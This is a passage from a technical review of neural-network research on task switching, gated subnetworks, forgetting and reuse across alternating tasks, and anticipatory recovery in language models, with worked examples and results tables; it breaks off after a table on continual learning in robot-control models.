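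In a linear network, compatibility is enough to make short blocks better. In the earlier example with output *w* + *vc*, a cue makes the tasks compatible. Training that network for 20 time constants, in four blocks of five, leaves the output for task 1 wrong by 0.5. Over the same total time, alternating the tasks so quickly that the weights follow the average of the two gradients leaves it wrong by only about 0.03. Long blocks waste training because the weights stop moving once the network has solved the current task, and only a switch can bring them closer to the common solution.

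Without the cue, no schedule helps this network, because rapid alternation only keeps its output near zero, which solves neither task. A network with two gated paths can do better, but only if its students become different, which requires training blocks long enough for the gates to separate.

Compatibility thus explains the direction of both results. It also fits Chen and colleagues' experiment on answer formats, where the schedule had almost no effect once a cue removed the conflict.

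The gated network differs from the others in several ways besides compatibility. It has separate paths and penalties, and its sweeps measured specialisation, whereas the 2026 studies used shared weights and measured accuracy. Adding a task cue to the gated network's input and repeating the block-length sweep would isolate the effect of compatibility. If compatibility is the explanation, the network with the cue should retain both tasks better with short blocks, even though its students might specialise less.

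## Does fast switching arise in networks without gates built for it?

In the gated network, one gate controls a whole student because the researchers wired it that way. Sandbrink and colleagues also tried their tasks on a fully connected linear network with two layers of weights, where every input feeds every hidden unit and every hidden unit feeds every output. Its output is

*y* = *W*⁽²⁾*W*⁽¹⁾*x*,

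where *W*⁽¹⁾ holds the first layer's weights and *W*⁽²⁾ the second's. The two conflicting teachers again had 20 inputs and 10 outputs, and they alternated in blocks without a cue.

The network has 20 hidden units, one for each row of each teacher, which is just enough to store both solutions. Suppose one hidden unit holds row 3 of *A* and another holds row 3 of *B*. Output 3 can then switch from *A* to *B* by reducing its second-layer weight from the first unit to near zero and increasing its weight from the second. If all ten outputs do this, the second layer acts as a set of gates, although the architecture doesn't require it to.

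Sandbrink and colleagues gave the second layer the same constraints as the gates, including the penalties on negative values and overall size. Its time constant was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the first layer. Over 30 blocks and ten random starts, the network recovered faster from switches with practice, and later recoveries took place mainly in the second layer.

### Sorting the hidden units

Any hidden unit can learn any row of either teacher, so the division between tasks is hard to see in the raw weights. Sandbrink and colleagues calculated the cosine between each unit's incoming weights and every teacher row, then assigned the unit to the row it matched best. They sorted the units into the order of the teachers' rows and rearranged the second layer's columns to match. They then averaged the second-layer weights for each teacher's units to get one gate value per teacher.

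After sorting, the second layer's weight matrix consists of two squares side by side, one for each teacher. The large weights lie along the diagonal of one square at the end of a block of task 1, and along the diagonal of the other at the end of a block of task 2.

Sorting by best match produces some order even in random weights. A random list of 20 numbers has a cosine of about 0.4 with the closest of 20 random teacher rows, so comparison with a control is important. When Sandbrink and colleagues removed the penalties, the same sorting revealed no gates that changed with the task. In the unsorted weights, each output had one large second-layer weight with the penalties but several without them, and these stayed the same in both tasks.

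This control kept its fast second layer, so removing the penalties was enough to make the network forget. This happens because, much as in the gated network, gradient descent without penalties ties the size of a hidden unit's outgoing weights to that of its incoming weights, so the unit can't become inactive without losing the row it had stored.

### Are the two constraints necessary and sufficient?

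Sandbrink and colleagues call different learning rates and penalties on the second layer "necessary and sufficient" for this division of labour. The control supports the claim that the penalties are necessary, at least at these settings, but it did not test the learning rate. In a sweep with fixed penalties, specialisation depended on how fast the second layer learned.

The same sweep suggests that the two constraints are not enough for specialisation, because a network with both can still fail to specialise if its training blocks are too short. All the runs also used two perpendicular teachers and a hidden layer with just enough units for both.

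A faster second layer may matter more in the fully connected network than faster gates did in the gated network. Each gate added up contributions from ten rows, which gave it an advantage on high-dimensional tasks. Each second-layer weight lacks this advantage because it affects only one output and responds only to the error in one row.

Fast switching can thus arise without built-in paths, but Sandbrink and colleagues still had to decide in advance which layer should behave like gates.

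### Images with two sets of labels

The image experiments bring back the explicit gates and test whether they still work in a nonlinear network. Sandbrink and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It reached about 90% accuracy on new images. They then fed the activity of its 64-unit last hidden layer into two gated students and passed the students' combined output through a sigmoid nonlinearity.

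Task 1 used the ordinary labels. Task 2 gave the even digits the labels 0 to 4 and the odd digits the labels 5 to 9, so a picture of a 2 was labeled 1 and a picture of a 3 was labeled 6. Only 0 and 9 kept their labels, so a network that had mastered one task would score 20% just after a switch. No fixed classifier could average more than 60% across the two tasks.

Training consisted of ten alternating blocks, with ten random starts. After the first few switches, the network with fast, penalised gates quickly returned to its original accuracy, and its two gates alternated. The control, which had slow gates and no penalties as in the main linear experiment, had to relearn the labels after every switch. The fast gates' learning rate was 2,000 times that of the weights, compared with 43 times in that experiment.

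The Fashion-MNIST test used the same design. Switching was about equally fast whether the two sets of labels agreed on two kinds of clothing or five. The first rearrangement was meant to order the clothes from upper body to lower body, and the second from warm-weather to cold-weather. The gates alternated in both versions. Accuracy just after a switch is a poor basis for comparing the two versions, because a perfect classifier for the old labels would start at 20% in the first and 50% in the second.

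These are easy tests of a nonlinear network. The hidden layer had already learned to distinguish the digits, and the second task only relabeled them. If one student has learned the ordinary labels, the other can solve the second task with the same ten rows of weights in a different order. The convolutional network never has to learn new features for one task while preserving those for another, a situation in which forgetting in deep networks would be harder to prevent.

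### Ordinary training can favour sharing

Many networks already contain a kind of gate, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is on for some examples and off for others. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) examined whether training divides these units between tasks. They matched ReLU networks to gated linear networks whose training they could analyse mathematically. Each path in the matching network represents a group of ReLUs that switch on and off together.

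The ReLU network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to produce the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found no unit that was active in only one context, whereas a modular solution would have a group of units for each. One group was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two. Each of these three groups also produced some wrong outputs, which the other groups learned to cancel.

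The network shares groups across contexts because groups that serve more contexts learn faster, as in Saxe and colleagues' routing task. Jarvis and colleagues ruled out most alternatives by proof and compared the remaining ones in simulation. A gated network with a separate path for each context learned more slowly and did not reproduce the ReLU network's loss.

In a simpler example, learning speed determined which solution a network used. Jarvis and colleagues trained the network on four points that form an exclusive-or pattern in two dimensions, while a third dimension separates the two classes by 2Δ. A single straight boundary works for any Δ above zero, but the network used one only when Δ exceeded about 0.82, because below that value a solution with a separate path for each point was faster to learn.

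With three, four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all but one, so groups were shared more widely as contexts were added. The pattern persisted with a second hidden layer. With three contexts, the first layer was used in every context, while groups in the second layer were again active in two.

None of this rules out the flexible regime, because the training conditions were different. The input always identified the context, and every update used data from all the contexts, so sharing units did not cause forgetting. In alternating blocks, a unit shared by two contexts would change during the blocks of both. However, Jarvis and colleagues' result does mean that units that can switch themselves off do not guarantee separate modules.

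The number of tasks may also matter. If the all-but-one pattern also held with two contexts, each context-dependent group would be active in only one of them and would look like a specialised module. An experiment with two alternating tasks could not then distinguish a tendency to specialise from a tendency to share as widely as possible. An experiment with three or more conflicting tasks would be a better test.

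### Modules that no single unit reveals

A network can also keep tasks separate without giving each one its own units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They looked for parts of a network's activity whose removal would impair performance on one task but not another. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

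The separation score depended on how the activity was divided. In networks with the tanh activation function, which levels off at both ends, dividing individual units between the tasks gave a score of 0.00. Searching for a better division of the units raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the axes of the activity, so that each part could be a combination of units, raised it to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation gave 0.47. Networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59 at the level of single units.

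Saha and colleagues used task labels to search for these combinations, then used separate data to test the effect of removing them. Their results show that a trained network can be separable, but not that it switches tasks faster with practice.

In a two-layer linear network, rotating the hidden activity and undoing the rotation in the second layer leaves every output unchanged. This limits what one can conclude from sorted hidden units, because a solution for one task could be spread across all 20 units, and matching individual units to teacher rows would miss it. The penalty on negative weights discourages most such rotations, but the unpenalised control has no such restriction. Its failure to recover faster is therefore better evidence of overwriting than its sorted weights are.

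### Recurrent networks that hold several tasks

Selecting one task can be difficult in a recurrent network even when the network has stored them all. Suppose its weight matrix is a sum of low-rank components, one for each task. Low-rank means that each component drives activity in only a few directions, and a single number sets each component's strength. If the network is large and these directions are random, the components barely overlap. In a linear network with a few such tasks, they would hardly affect one another.

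The components interfere with each other if the neurons saturate, because high activity makes every neuron less responsive to further input. All the components share the same average responsiveness, called the gain. A component can sustain its activity only if the product of the gain, the component's strength and its tendency to amplify itself is at least 1.

If two components each have an amplification of 0.8 and their strengths are 2.2 and 2.0, the stronger one's activity grows until the gain falls to 1/(2.2 × 0.8), or about 0.57. The product of gain, strength and amplification for the weaker component is then 0.57 × 2.0 × 0.8, or about 0.91. This is below 1, so its activity dies away, and the network settles on the stronger task from any starting state. With random components of this kind, extra input in the weaker task's direction cannot select that task either, because the input changes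 the gain for both tasks equally.

Raising the weaker component's strength from 2.0 to just above 2.2 reverses the outcome. When the number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the small overlaps between tasks also add up to chaotic fluctuations that can drown out every task. Strengthening one component enough still selects its task, and the others can stay as they are. In a network that holds 1,000 tasks, this means adjusting one component in 1,000.

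Each strength acts as a gate, and a small change in it can replace one pattern of activity with another. But a theorist constructed the weights in this calculation, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would produce such components from alternating tasks, or learn to adjust their strengths after a switch.

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, trained recurrent networks on two alternating tasks. Their design is inspired by the connections between the brain's cortex and cerebellum. A recurrent core of 64 units sends its activity to a second module, which processes it without feedback and returns a correction that the core adds to its next input. For comparison, they trained a plain recurrent network with about the same number of adjustable weights.

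Both tasks used sequences of zeros and ones. In one, the network had to report whether the latest digit matched the digit *N* − 1 steps earlier. In the other, it had to report whether the last *N* digits contained an odd or even number of ones. During training, *N* increased by one whenever accuracy exceeded 98%. Whenever *N* reached a multiple of five, the task switched without changing *N*.

The values in the table are averages over three random starts. Total progress is the area under the curve of difficulty reached during training, averaged across the two tasks.

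| Network | Epochs to advance one level after a switch | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 59.67 | 3,187 |
| Core and module, both trained | 31.00 | 5,644 |
| Core frozen after the easiest level, module trained | 40.33 | 4,984 |

The added module nearly halved the time needed after a switch. This speed differs from the flexible regime's because each task returned at a level the network had not yet solved, so the measured time includes both recovering the old skill and learning a harder version of it. Voce and colleagues also averaged over the switches, so their results do not show whether recovery got faster with practice.

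Freezing the core fixed only about 4,000 weights and left the module's roughly 37,000 free to change, so it does not show that the network was selecting among stored solutions. Each task also had its own output weights, trained only while that task was active, which protected part of each solution by design. The module's advantage was smaller in single-task tests with a more elaborate recurrent core, the gated recurrent unit.

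Other recurrent designs include a built-in selector. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, a separate system infers the current context probabilistically and uses it to gate the recurrent network. Such a design can support flexible behaviour, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce a selector.

### Larger networks and transformers

The closest larger-scale attempt also uses explicit gates. Njupoun and colleagues trained their gated subnetworks on a sequence of two-way image classifications, such as telling 3s from 4s. Final accuracy on the earlier MNIST tasks averaged 97.8%, compared with 30.1% for ordinary training and 45.6% for elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights important for earlier tasks.

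Before each test, they froze the weights and fitted the gates to a small set of labelled examples, 64 in the main results. This resembles the test of retraining only the gates after a switch, but it is weaker evidence of a stored solution because these networks have a gate for every unit in every subnetwork. Fitting the gates alone gave 85.1% accuracy even on an MNIST task the network had never trained on. The 12.7-point difference between old and new tasks better indicates how much training on the old tasks contributed. Each task appeared only once in training, so the experiment does not show whether switching speeds up with repetition.

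Learned gates also improved retention in Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*. Each task combined two cues, one for the relevant feature of a stimulus, such as colour, and one for the finger that should respond. The networks learned one set of tasks, then another, and were then tested on the first set without retraining. In the smallest setting, a network whose cues controlled multiplicative gates kept 88.50% accuracy, compared with 67.76% for a standard network. A version that joined the same information as lists of numbers instead of multiplying it kept only 50.19%.

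When the first task set contained six of the nine possible tasks instead of three, all the networks forgot less, and the gated ones forgot almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues supplied the cues throughout and switched task sets once, so their gates had to learn how to use a task's identity but not how to infer it from errors.

Fewer studies of this kind have used transformers. In *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, Gros (2025) tested small transformers on streams of symbols in which control symbols indicated the current task. The tasks included counting up, adding and copying in reverse. Standard transformers could not solve the combined problem. Because the task changed within the input, a successful network would have had to switch tasks without changing its weights.

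As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the flexible regime in a transformer or any other large network trained on conflicting tasks in alternating blocks without a cue. Sandbrink and colleagues left recurrent networks and transformers to future work. A convincing reproduction would have to show that the network recovers its performance faster over many returns to the same tasks, and that changing a small set of fast variables can restore each solution while the remaining weights stay frozen.

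## Can solutions stored for old tasks be reused on new ones?

A network that stores a separate solution for each task can switch back to any of them quickly, but the stored solutions may help little on a new task. Suppose a gated network holds perfect copies of two teachers, *A* and *B*, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and it can open only one gate at a time. If the new task is *A* + *B*, opening either gate removes half of the loss the network would have with no output, and the network has to change its weights to remove the rest. If it could fully open both gates at once, it would solve the new task without changing its weights.

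Reusing stored solutions on a new task is a stronger test than returning quickly to an old one. Both require a network to keep its old solutions and select among them, but for reuse it must also combine those solutions, or parts of them, in ways that its training never required.

### Sums and rows of old tasks

Sandbrink and colleagues ran two tests of reuse on their gated linear network. They gave it three paths, 20 inputs and six outputs, and first trained it on three teachers, *A*, *B* and *C*, in alternating blocks. They then switched to new tasks built from the same teachers. Both the weights and the gates kept learning, so the tests measure how fast the network learns the new tasks.

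In the first test, the new tasks were the sums *A* + *B*, *A* + *C* and *B* + *C*. The flexible network learned them much faster than the forgetful control, which had equally fast gates but no penalties. In each new task, the gate for the unused teacher closed and the other two opened equally, while the students stayed aligned with *A*, *B* and *C*. The control had no specialized students to combine, because all its students had followed whichever task was active.

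The flexible network's weights probably changed a little too, because the penalty on the sum of the gates discourages the new solution. Each old task needs one gate at 1, but *A* + *B* needs two, which makes the sum 2. The network can avoid the penalty by setting both gates to ½, but then both students must double in size to solve the task. The alignment measure would not change with this growth, because a cosine does not depend on size.

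In the second test, each new task took alternate rows from different teachers, such as odd-numbered outputs from *A* and even-numbered ones from *B*. One gate per student cannot produce this mixture, because a gate scales all of its student's rows equally. At best, the network could open the gates for *A* and *B* halfway, which would still leave half the loss of a network that outputs nothing. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore gave every row of every student its own gate, 18 in all, so the network could use row 1 of *A* without row 2.

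With separate row gates, one student can hold rows from several teachers, so the researchers regrouped the rows by best match, as they did with the hidden units of the fully connected network. Each row gate also responds to the error in one row instead of the total error of six. A time constant one sixth as long (0.005 instead of 0.03) compensates for this.

The flexible network again adapted quickly and the control did not. The extra gates alone could not have solved an arbitrary new task. For a fourth teacher with random rows, the three stored rows for each output could reproduce on average only 3/20 of the new row's squared length, leaving 85% of the loss.

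Neither test shows exactly how much the earlier training helped, because the control and the flexible network have different penalties. A better control would be a new network with the same penalties as the flexible network, trained only on the new tasks. Sandbrink and colleagues did train a flexible network on sums from the start, but they used different time constants and penalty strengths.

Njupoun and colleagues ran a stricter test with images, in which only the gates could adapt to the new tasks. For example, a network that had learned to tell 3s from 4s and 5s from 6s then had to tell 3s from 6s. Accuracy was 95.6% on new pairs of familiar digits, 10.5 points higher than on the digit task the network had never trained on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the accuracies were 89.5% and 64.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Familiar components therefore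 improve on what fitting the gates alone can achieve, especially on the harder images.

### New combinations of cues

Zhang and colleagues tested reuse without any training on the new tasks. Each task paired a feature cue, such as colour or shape, with a finger cue, so four cues of each kind made 16 tasks. The feature's value determined whether the correct response was left or right.

The first training phase included 5,000 trials of each task in random order. Before training the networks on new pairings in the second phase, Zhang and colleagues tested them on those pairings without feedback. The researchers ran each version 70 times and kept the first 50 runs that exceeded 99% accuracy, so the results describe only networks that had learned their training tasks well.

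The standard networks were multilayer perceptrons, which processed the cues and the stimulus together in the same stacked layers. The gating and concatenation networks had a separate stream for the cues, which acted on the stimulus signals at an early and a later stage. At both stages, the gating networks multiplied the stimulus signals by the cue signals, while the concatenation networks joined the two sets of signals.

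In the smallest setting, retaining old tasks was not enough for a network to reuse their solutions on new ones. The networks first learned two tasks using two features and two fingers, such as colour with the index finger and shape with the middle finger. A gating network later retained these tasks well, but every design scored only about 25% on new pairings of feature and finger, which is chance level with four possible responses.

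Either cue alone identified the task during training, so training did not require the networks to treat the two cues separately. On a new pairing, a network that followed only the feature cue would always use the wrong finger and score 0%, while one that followed only the finger cue would use the right finger but judge the wrong feature, and would score 50%. An even mixture of the two gives 25%. This would also explain why the networks scored about 24% after learning three of the nine tasks in the setting with three features and three fingers, where guessing would give only 17%.

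Training on more of the possible tasks improved both reuse and retention. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with ranges covering the gating and concatenation networks. Gating generally worked better.

| Tasks in the first phase | New pairings: perceptron | New pairings: gating and concatenation | Old tasks: perceptron | Old tasks: gating and concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | about 24 | 23–25 | 55 | 60–76 |
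| 8 of 16 | 44 | 54–81 | 71 | 85–93 |
| 12 of 16 | 66 | 76–95 | 88 | 96–98 |

The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues represented each cue as a point and each task as a line between its two cues. A set of tasks is connected if you can follow the lines from any cue to any other. For example, the tasks "colour with the index finger" and "shape with the index finger" connect colour to shape through the index-finger cue they share.

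When the first phase included eight of the 16 tasks, the perceptron scored 38–43% on new pairings after training on connected sets and 0–16% after training on disconnected ones. The gating and concatenation networks scored 54–88% after connected sets and 0–65% after disconnected ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of connection. One of the disconnected sets left out two of the four fingers, so no network trained on it could have learned to respond with them.

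The 17 distinct connected sets allow a fairer comparison because every cue appears in each of them. In three of the four gating and concatenation networks, accuracy on new pairings was higher when the average path between cues was shorter, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.97. The fourth, a gating network, showed no clear relation, probably because its accuracy was already close to its maximum. The perceptrons showed no clear relation either.

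Zhang and colleagues also found that, after training on more tasks, one part of the gating network's cue stream responded mainly to the feature cue and another mainly to the finger cue, while the perceptron kept the two mixed. The gating network separated the cues about equally strongly after connected and disconnected sets, so this separation cannot by itself explain why connected sets led to better reuse.

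These networks received cues identifying every task, so a new task appeared as an unfamiliar pairing of two familiar cues. The gated linear network instead had to use its errors to identify which old components it needed, although it could train on the new tasks.

### Reusing the stages of a task

The model in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* also receives the name of the task, but it must infer the current stage. In one task, the model waits, sees a direction, remembers it after it disappears, and then responds in that direction. Another task has the same stages except that the response must be in the opposite direction. The main experiment used six tasks built from ten stages.

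The "what" part of the model is a statistical description of the tasks. It estimates the typical inputs and correct outputs in each stage, and how likely each stage is to follow another in each task. During training, it infers the current stage from the task's name, the inputs and the correct outputs. During testing, it uses only the name and the inputs so far. When a pattern in a trial matches no known stage, the algorithm assigns it to an unused slot, so the researchers do not have to specify the number of stages in advance.

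The "how" part is a recurrent network with 256 units. Each stage has its own set of weights, including a recurrent component of rank three, which has far fewer parameters than a full weight matrix. At every moment, the network averages these sets, weighted by the probability of each stage. The probabilities act as gates, so they also protect the weights of stages that are not under way. The researchers also halved a stage's learning rate after each task that used it, which makes the weights of a shared stage harder to overwrite.

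The network learned the six tasks one after another, without returning to any of them, and continued to perform well on all six. It did so in all four task orders tested. The comparison methods forgot more, although they too received the task's name. One of them, which avoids changing the weights in directions that earlier tasks use, forgot less than ordinary training but had increasing difficulty learning later tasks.

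Practice on one task made nearly every other task faster to learn. If the researchers stopped training on a task before the network had mastered it, the loss on that task also kept falling while the network trained on the next one, provided the two shared stages. However, when a task that required memory followed one with few stages in common, its loss fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly higher than when the network learned the task from scratch.

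To test reuse, the researchers trained the model on three related tasks, then introduced a fourth that put familiar stages in a new order. They froze the recurrent network and updated only the "what" part. The model reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three other methods with the same earlier training reached 53% to 64% accuracy after 512 trials in which all their weights could change.

The large difference is partly due to how the researchers designed the model. The new task contained no new stage, and they built the "what" part on the assumption that tasks are sequences of shared stages, which fits these tasks perfectly. The model also separates only stages whose inputs or correct outputs differ. Waiting for a direction and remembering one have the same inputs and correct outputs, so the model merged them and had to use a single set of weights for both.

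### The cost of sharing

When tasks share a component, training on one can improve or damage performance on the others. Suppose a gated network has perfect copies of *A* and *B*, and a new task requires *A* + *B*′. Each row of *B*′ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the corresponding row of *B*. With both gates at 1, the copies nearly solve the new task, leaving a loss of 0.1 per row.

If the gates stay at 1 while the weights change to remove this loss, each student makes half of the correction, because the error depends only on the sum of their outputs. Student *A* therefore changes even though the new task uses *A* unchanged. The loss on each old task rises from zero to 0.025 per row, which is 5% of the loss with no output. If *B*′ were perpendicular to *B*, the loss would rise to 50% of that level. A spare path could learn *B*′ without changing either student, but it would have to start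 from scratch.

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate weights. In task A, a network learned the summer and winter positions of six plants on a circular dial. Each plant's winter position was its summer position rotated by a fixed angle. Task B used six new plants and an angle that was the same, slightly different or very different. The networks then returned to task A. One recurrent network used the same 50 units for both tasks. The other had two modules of 25 units, one for each task's plants, and a shared output layer.

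The separate modules protected task A whatever the angle in task B, but they transferred little between tasks. In the single network, learning a different angle for task B shifted later answers on task A toward the new angle. This harmed task A most when the angles were very different and the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the two designs performed about equally well.

Korte and colleagues attribute this to the number of independent patterns of activity a network uses. Small initial weights led to fewer patterns, so the tasks had to compete for them. They acknowledge that initial weight size also affects other aspects of training, so the experiment does not isolate the number of patterns as the cause.

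Zhang and colleagues' perceptrons had a similar problem with shared components. Among the 17 connected sets, the perceptrons forgot more when the average path between cues was shorter (the correlation between path length and retention was 0.69 for one perceptron and 0.76 for the other). The gating and concatenation networks kept at least 90% accuracy on the old tasks after every connected set. The perceptron result is hard to interpret because the second phase always used the eight remaining tasks, so changing the first set also changed what the networks learned afterwards.

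Gates let a network share weights between some tasks and use different weights for others. In Njupoun and colleagues' networks, two tasks had nearly identical gate settings if they involved the same two digits, and almost unrelated settings if they had no digits in common. The networks could therefore reuse subnetworks for related tasks, while training on unrelated tasks mostly changed different weights.

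## Do large pretrained networks stop forgetting material that keeps returning?

A language model that repeatedly trains on the same documents in the same order can partly recover a forgotten document before training on it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) discovered this effect in *Reawakening knowledge* and called it anticipatory recovery. "Anticipatory" describes only the timing, since the model never sees two documents together and its training doesn't require it to predict which document comes next.

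### Recovery before a document returns

Yang and colleagues took language models from the Pythia family, which had already been trained on a large collection of text, and trained them further on news articles from outside that collection. In their first experiment, they trained a model with one billion weights on 100 randomly chosen articles, one at a time, with ten steps of gradient descent on each. They went through the articles five times, always in the same order. Each article is a task here, and its ten steps are a block. After every block, they measured the loss on all 100 articles. They tested the model on its training articles because they were studying memory, not generalisation.

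During the second pass, the loss on article 1 rose as the model trained on other articles. It peaked around article 60 and then fell, although the model was still training on other articles. By the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The other articles showed the same pattern.

When the researchers reshuffled the other 99 articles on every pass, the loss on article 1 kept rising until that article came up again. Article 1 came first in every pass whether or not the others were reshuffled, so the gap between its appearances was the same and only the order of the articles in between differed.

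To compare models, Yang and colleagues define a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak − before) / (peak − after).

Here "after" is the loss right after the model trains on a document, "peak" is the highest loss before the document returns, and "before" is the loss just before the model trains on it again, each averaged over all documents. If the loss is 1 after training, climbs to 3 and falls to 2 by the time the document returns, the score is 0.5. If the loss only rises, the score is 0.

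Larger models recovered more, and the score rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights. Pretraining strengthened the effect, but models with 410 million and one billion weights also showed it when they started from random weights. Variants of the larger model that started from random weights recovered noticeably only with at least eight layers and at least 512 numbers to represent each token.

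Training on documents in a fixed order also lowers the loss on the next document. The table gives the average loss on each of 100 articles just before the model trained on it, from the second pass to the fifth.

| Weights in the model | Fixed order | Reshuffled on every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

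The fixed order reduced this loss by 19% to 32%, but it may not produce a better final model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares training orders for models with 59 to 511 million weights that made several passes over the same billion tokens. Reshuffling the pieces of text within each pass hardly changed the loss, while repeating each piece many times in a row raised it considerably. A fixed order is therefore most useful when a system has to perform well on the next item in a routine.

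### What strengthens and weakens the effect

Recovery was generally stronger when the model fitted each document better before moving on. It increased with more gradient steps per document, with more pretraining, and when Yang and colleagues replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With one step per document, there was no recovery at the usual learning rate and only slight recovery at a rate ten times higher.

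Longer documents weakened the effect, though extra gradient steps made up for this. Freezing the model's first layers also weakened it, as did varying the documents between passes by hiding some tokens or shifting which part of the article the model saw. The number of documents mattered less, and recovery was clear in cycles of 10 to 200 documents.

Two further experiments show how much of the order has to stay fixed. In the first, Yang and colleagues used 25 articles and reshuffled all but the first and last on every pass. Article 1 still showed some recovery, so it was enough that the same article always came directly before it, at the end of the previous pass. In the second, they followed 20 articles in a fixed order with between 20 and 100 new articles that never appeared again. Articles 2 to 20 still showed recovery, even though the time between their appearances varied from pass to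 pass. Recovery therefore depends on which documents come just before and does not require a regular interval.

Yang and colleagues also found the effect in a transformer that generates images and in two image classifiers, one of them a convolutional network, but it was strongest in language models.

### Why neighbouring documents help each other

Linear regression is a simple case where the loss on a task falls before the task returns. In the rotating-line example, the loss on the first task is close to its maximum after 90 one-degree turns. As the line of solutions keeps turning, it approaches its original position from the other side, so the loss falls, and is almost zero just before the first task returns after 180 turns. Training on each task helps with the next because neighbouring tasks have similar solutions.

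Randomly chosen news articles have no such arrangement at first, so training has to create it, and Yang and colleagues found several signs that it does. When they reversed the order locally, training on an article helped the model with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it. This suggests that the model had come to represent neighbouring articles similarly, and that an article does not specifically trigger the next one.

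The weights showed a matching pattern. After the researchers subtracted a moving average to remove the slow drift common to all the articles, the remaining variation was similar for neighbouring articles and repeated on every pass. The weights of the model's output layer, plotted along the three directions in which they varied most, followed a helix that made one turn per pass and gradually tightened. The loss on an article fell as this path returned toward the point where the model had last trained on that article.

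The tightening of the helix reflects a second process, in which the model's internal activity for article 1 changed less with each pass while the model trained on other articles. As a result, the model also forgot less overall. Repetition has the same effect in linear classifiers. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) proved in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* that their forgetting vanishes over repeated cycles of compatible tasks.

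The gradients fit this account less well. After four passes, the gradients of adjacent articles were most similar in the middle of the sequence, far from the article on which training had just stopped. If similarity between neighbours were the whole explanation, they should have been about equally similar throughout the cycle. Training on one article also helped its neighbours most when they were some distance from where training had stopped.

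Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with one slow part and one fast part. Each document *i* is a fixed list of random numbers *x*ᵢ. A slowly changing matrix *P* turns it into a representation *Px*ᵢ, and a fast vector *w* has to match that representation. In the simplest version, the loss on document *i* is

½|*Px*ᵢ − *w*|².

When the model trains on document *i*, *P* takes one gradient step, and then *w* moves directly to *Px*ᵢ, which brings the loss on that document to zero. The loss on any other document is then half the squared distance between its representation and that of document *i*.

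Before the jump, *w* still holds the representation of the previous document, so the gradient step pulls *Px*ᵢ toward it. Over many passes, this smooths out the differences between neighbours. Differences that alternate from one document to the next fade quickly, while a single loop around the whole cycle fades most slowly. Suppose there are 25 documents with perpendicular inputs, and each step moves a representation a tenth of the way toward its predecessor. After 20 passes, more than 90% of the loop remains, but only about 2% of the fastest-varying pattern. If the representations lie evenly spaced on a circle, the loss on a document peaks when training is halfway around the cycle, and the recovery score is 0.98.

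This explains the loop and its single turn per pass, but only in the small model. In that model, recovery keeps growing over many passes, whereas in language models it reaches full strength within two or three. Yang and colleagues suggest that large networks show the effect because they can fit a new document within a few steps, as *w* does, and have enough capacity to bring neighbouring representations together. They acknowledge that the small model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models, and that they tested most of the factors affecting it in only one setting.

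There appears to be no direct replication or complete theory as of December 2026. The closest related finding is in *Fresh in memory* (2025), which reports that a language model's internal activity linearly encodes how recently the model trained on a piece of material. This trace of training order need not lower the loss on the next document.

### Recovery without a selector

Anticipatory recovery and the flexible regime both speed up the return to old material, but in nearly opposite ways. In the gated network, the students move apart and the gates select among them. In Yang and colleagues' small model, which has no mechanism for selecting a stored solution, the slow matrix brings neighbouring documents closer together, so the fast vector doesn't have to move as far.

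The timing also differs. The gated network starts to recover only after a switch, because its gates respond to errors on the new task. It should therefore still recover when the task order is unpredictable, whereas anticipatory recovery disappears when the order changes on every pass.

Anticipatory recovery also needs tasks that are at least partly compatible. One set of weights can fit all the news articles, and the loss on all of them fell as training continued. With the single weight that alternates between targets of +1 and −1, every step toward −1 increases the loss on task 1, so that loss can't fall during a block of task 2.

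### When sequential training causes little forgetting

Some large pretrained models forget so little that they have almost nothing to recover. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on a sequence of simulated tasks, such as moving objects to a given place, without keeping data from earlier tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the actions from a model's successful attempts more likely. As in Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's experiments, training changed only small LoRA adapters.

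On three sets of tasks, the model's success rate on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point on average as it learned later ones, and on one set it rose. Final success rates were between 81% and 93%, at most five points below those of a model trained on all the tasks together. Forgetting also stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks.

Hu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in success on a task after the model has learned it.

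| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Network with 12 million weights instead of 7 billion | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 7.3 | 40.9 |

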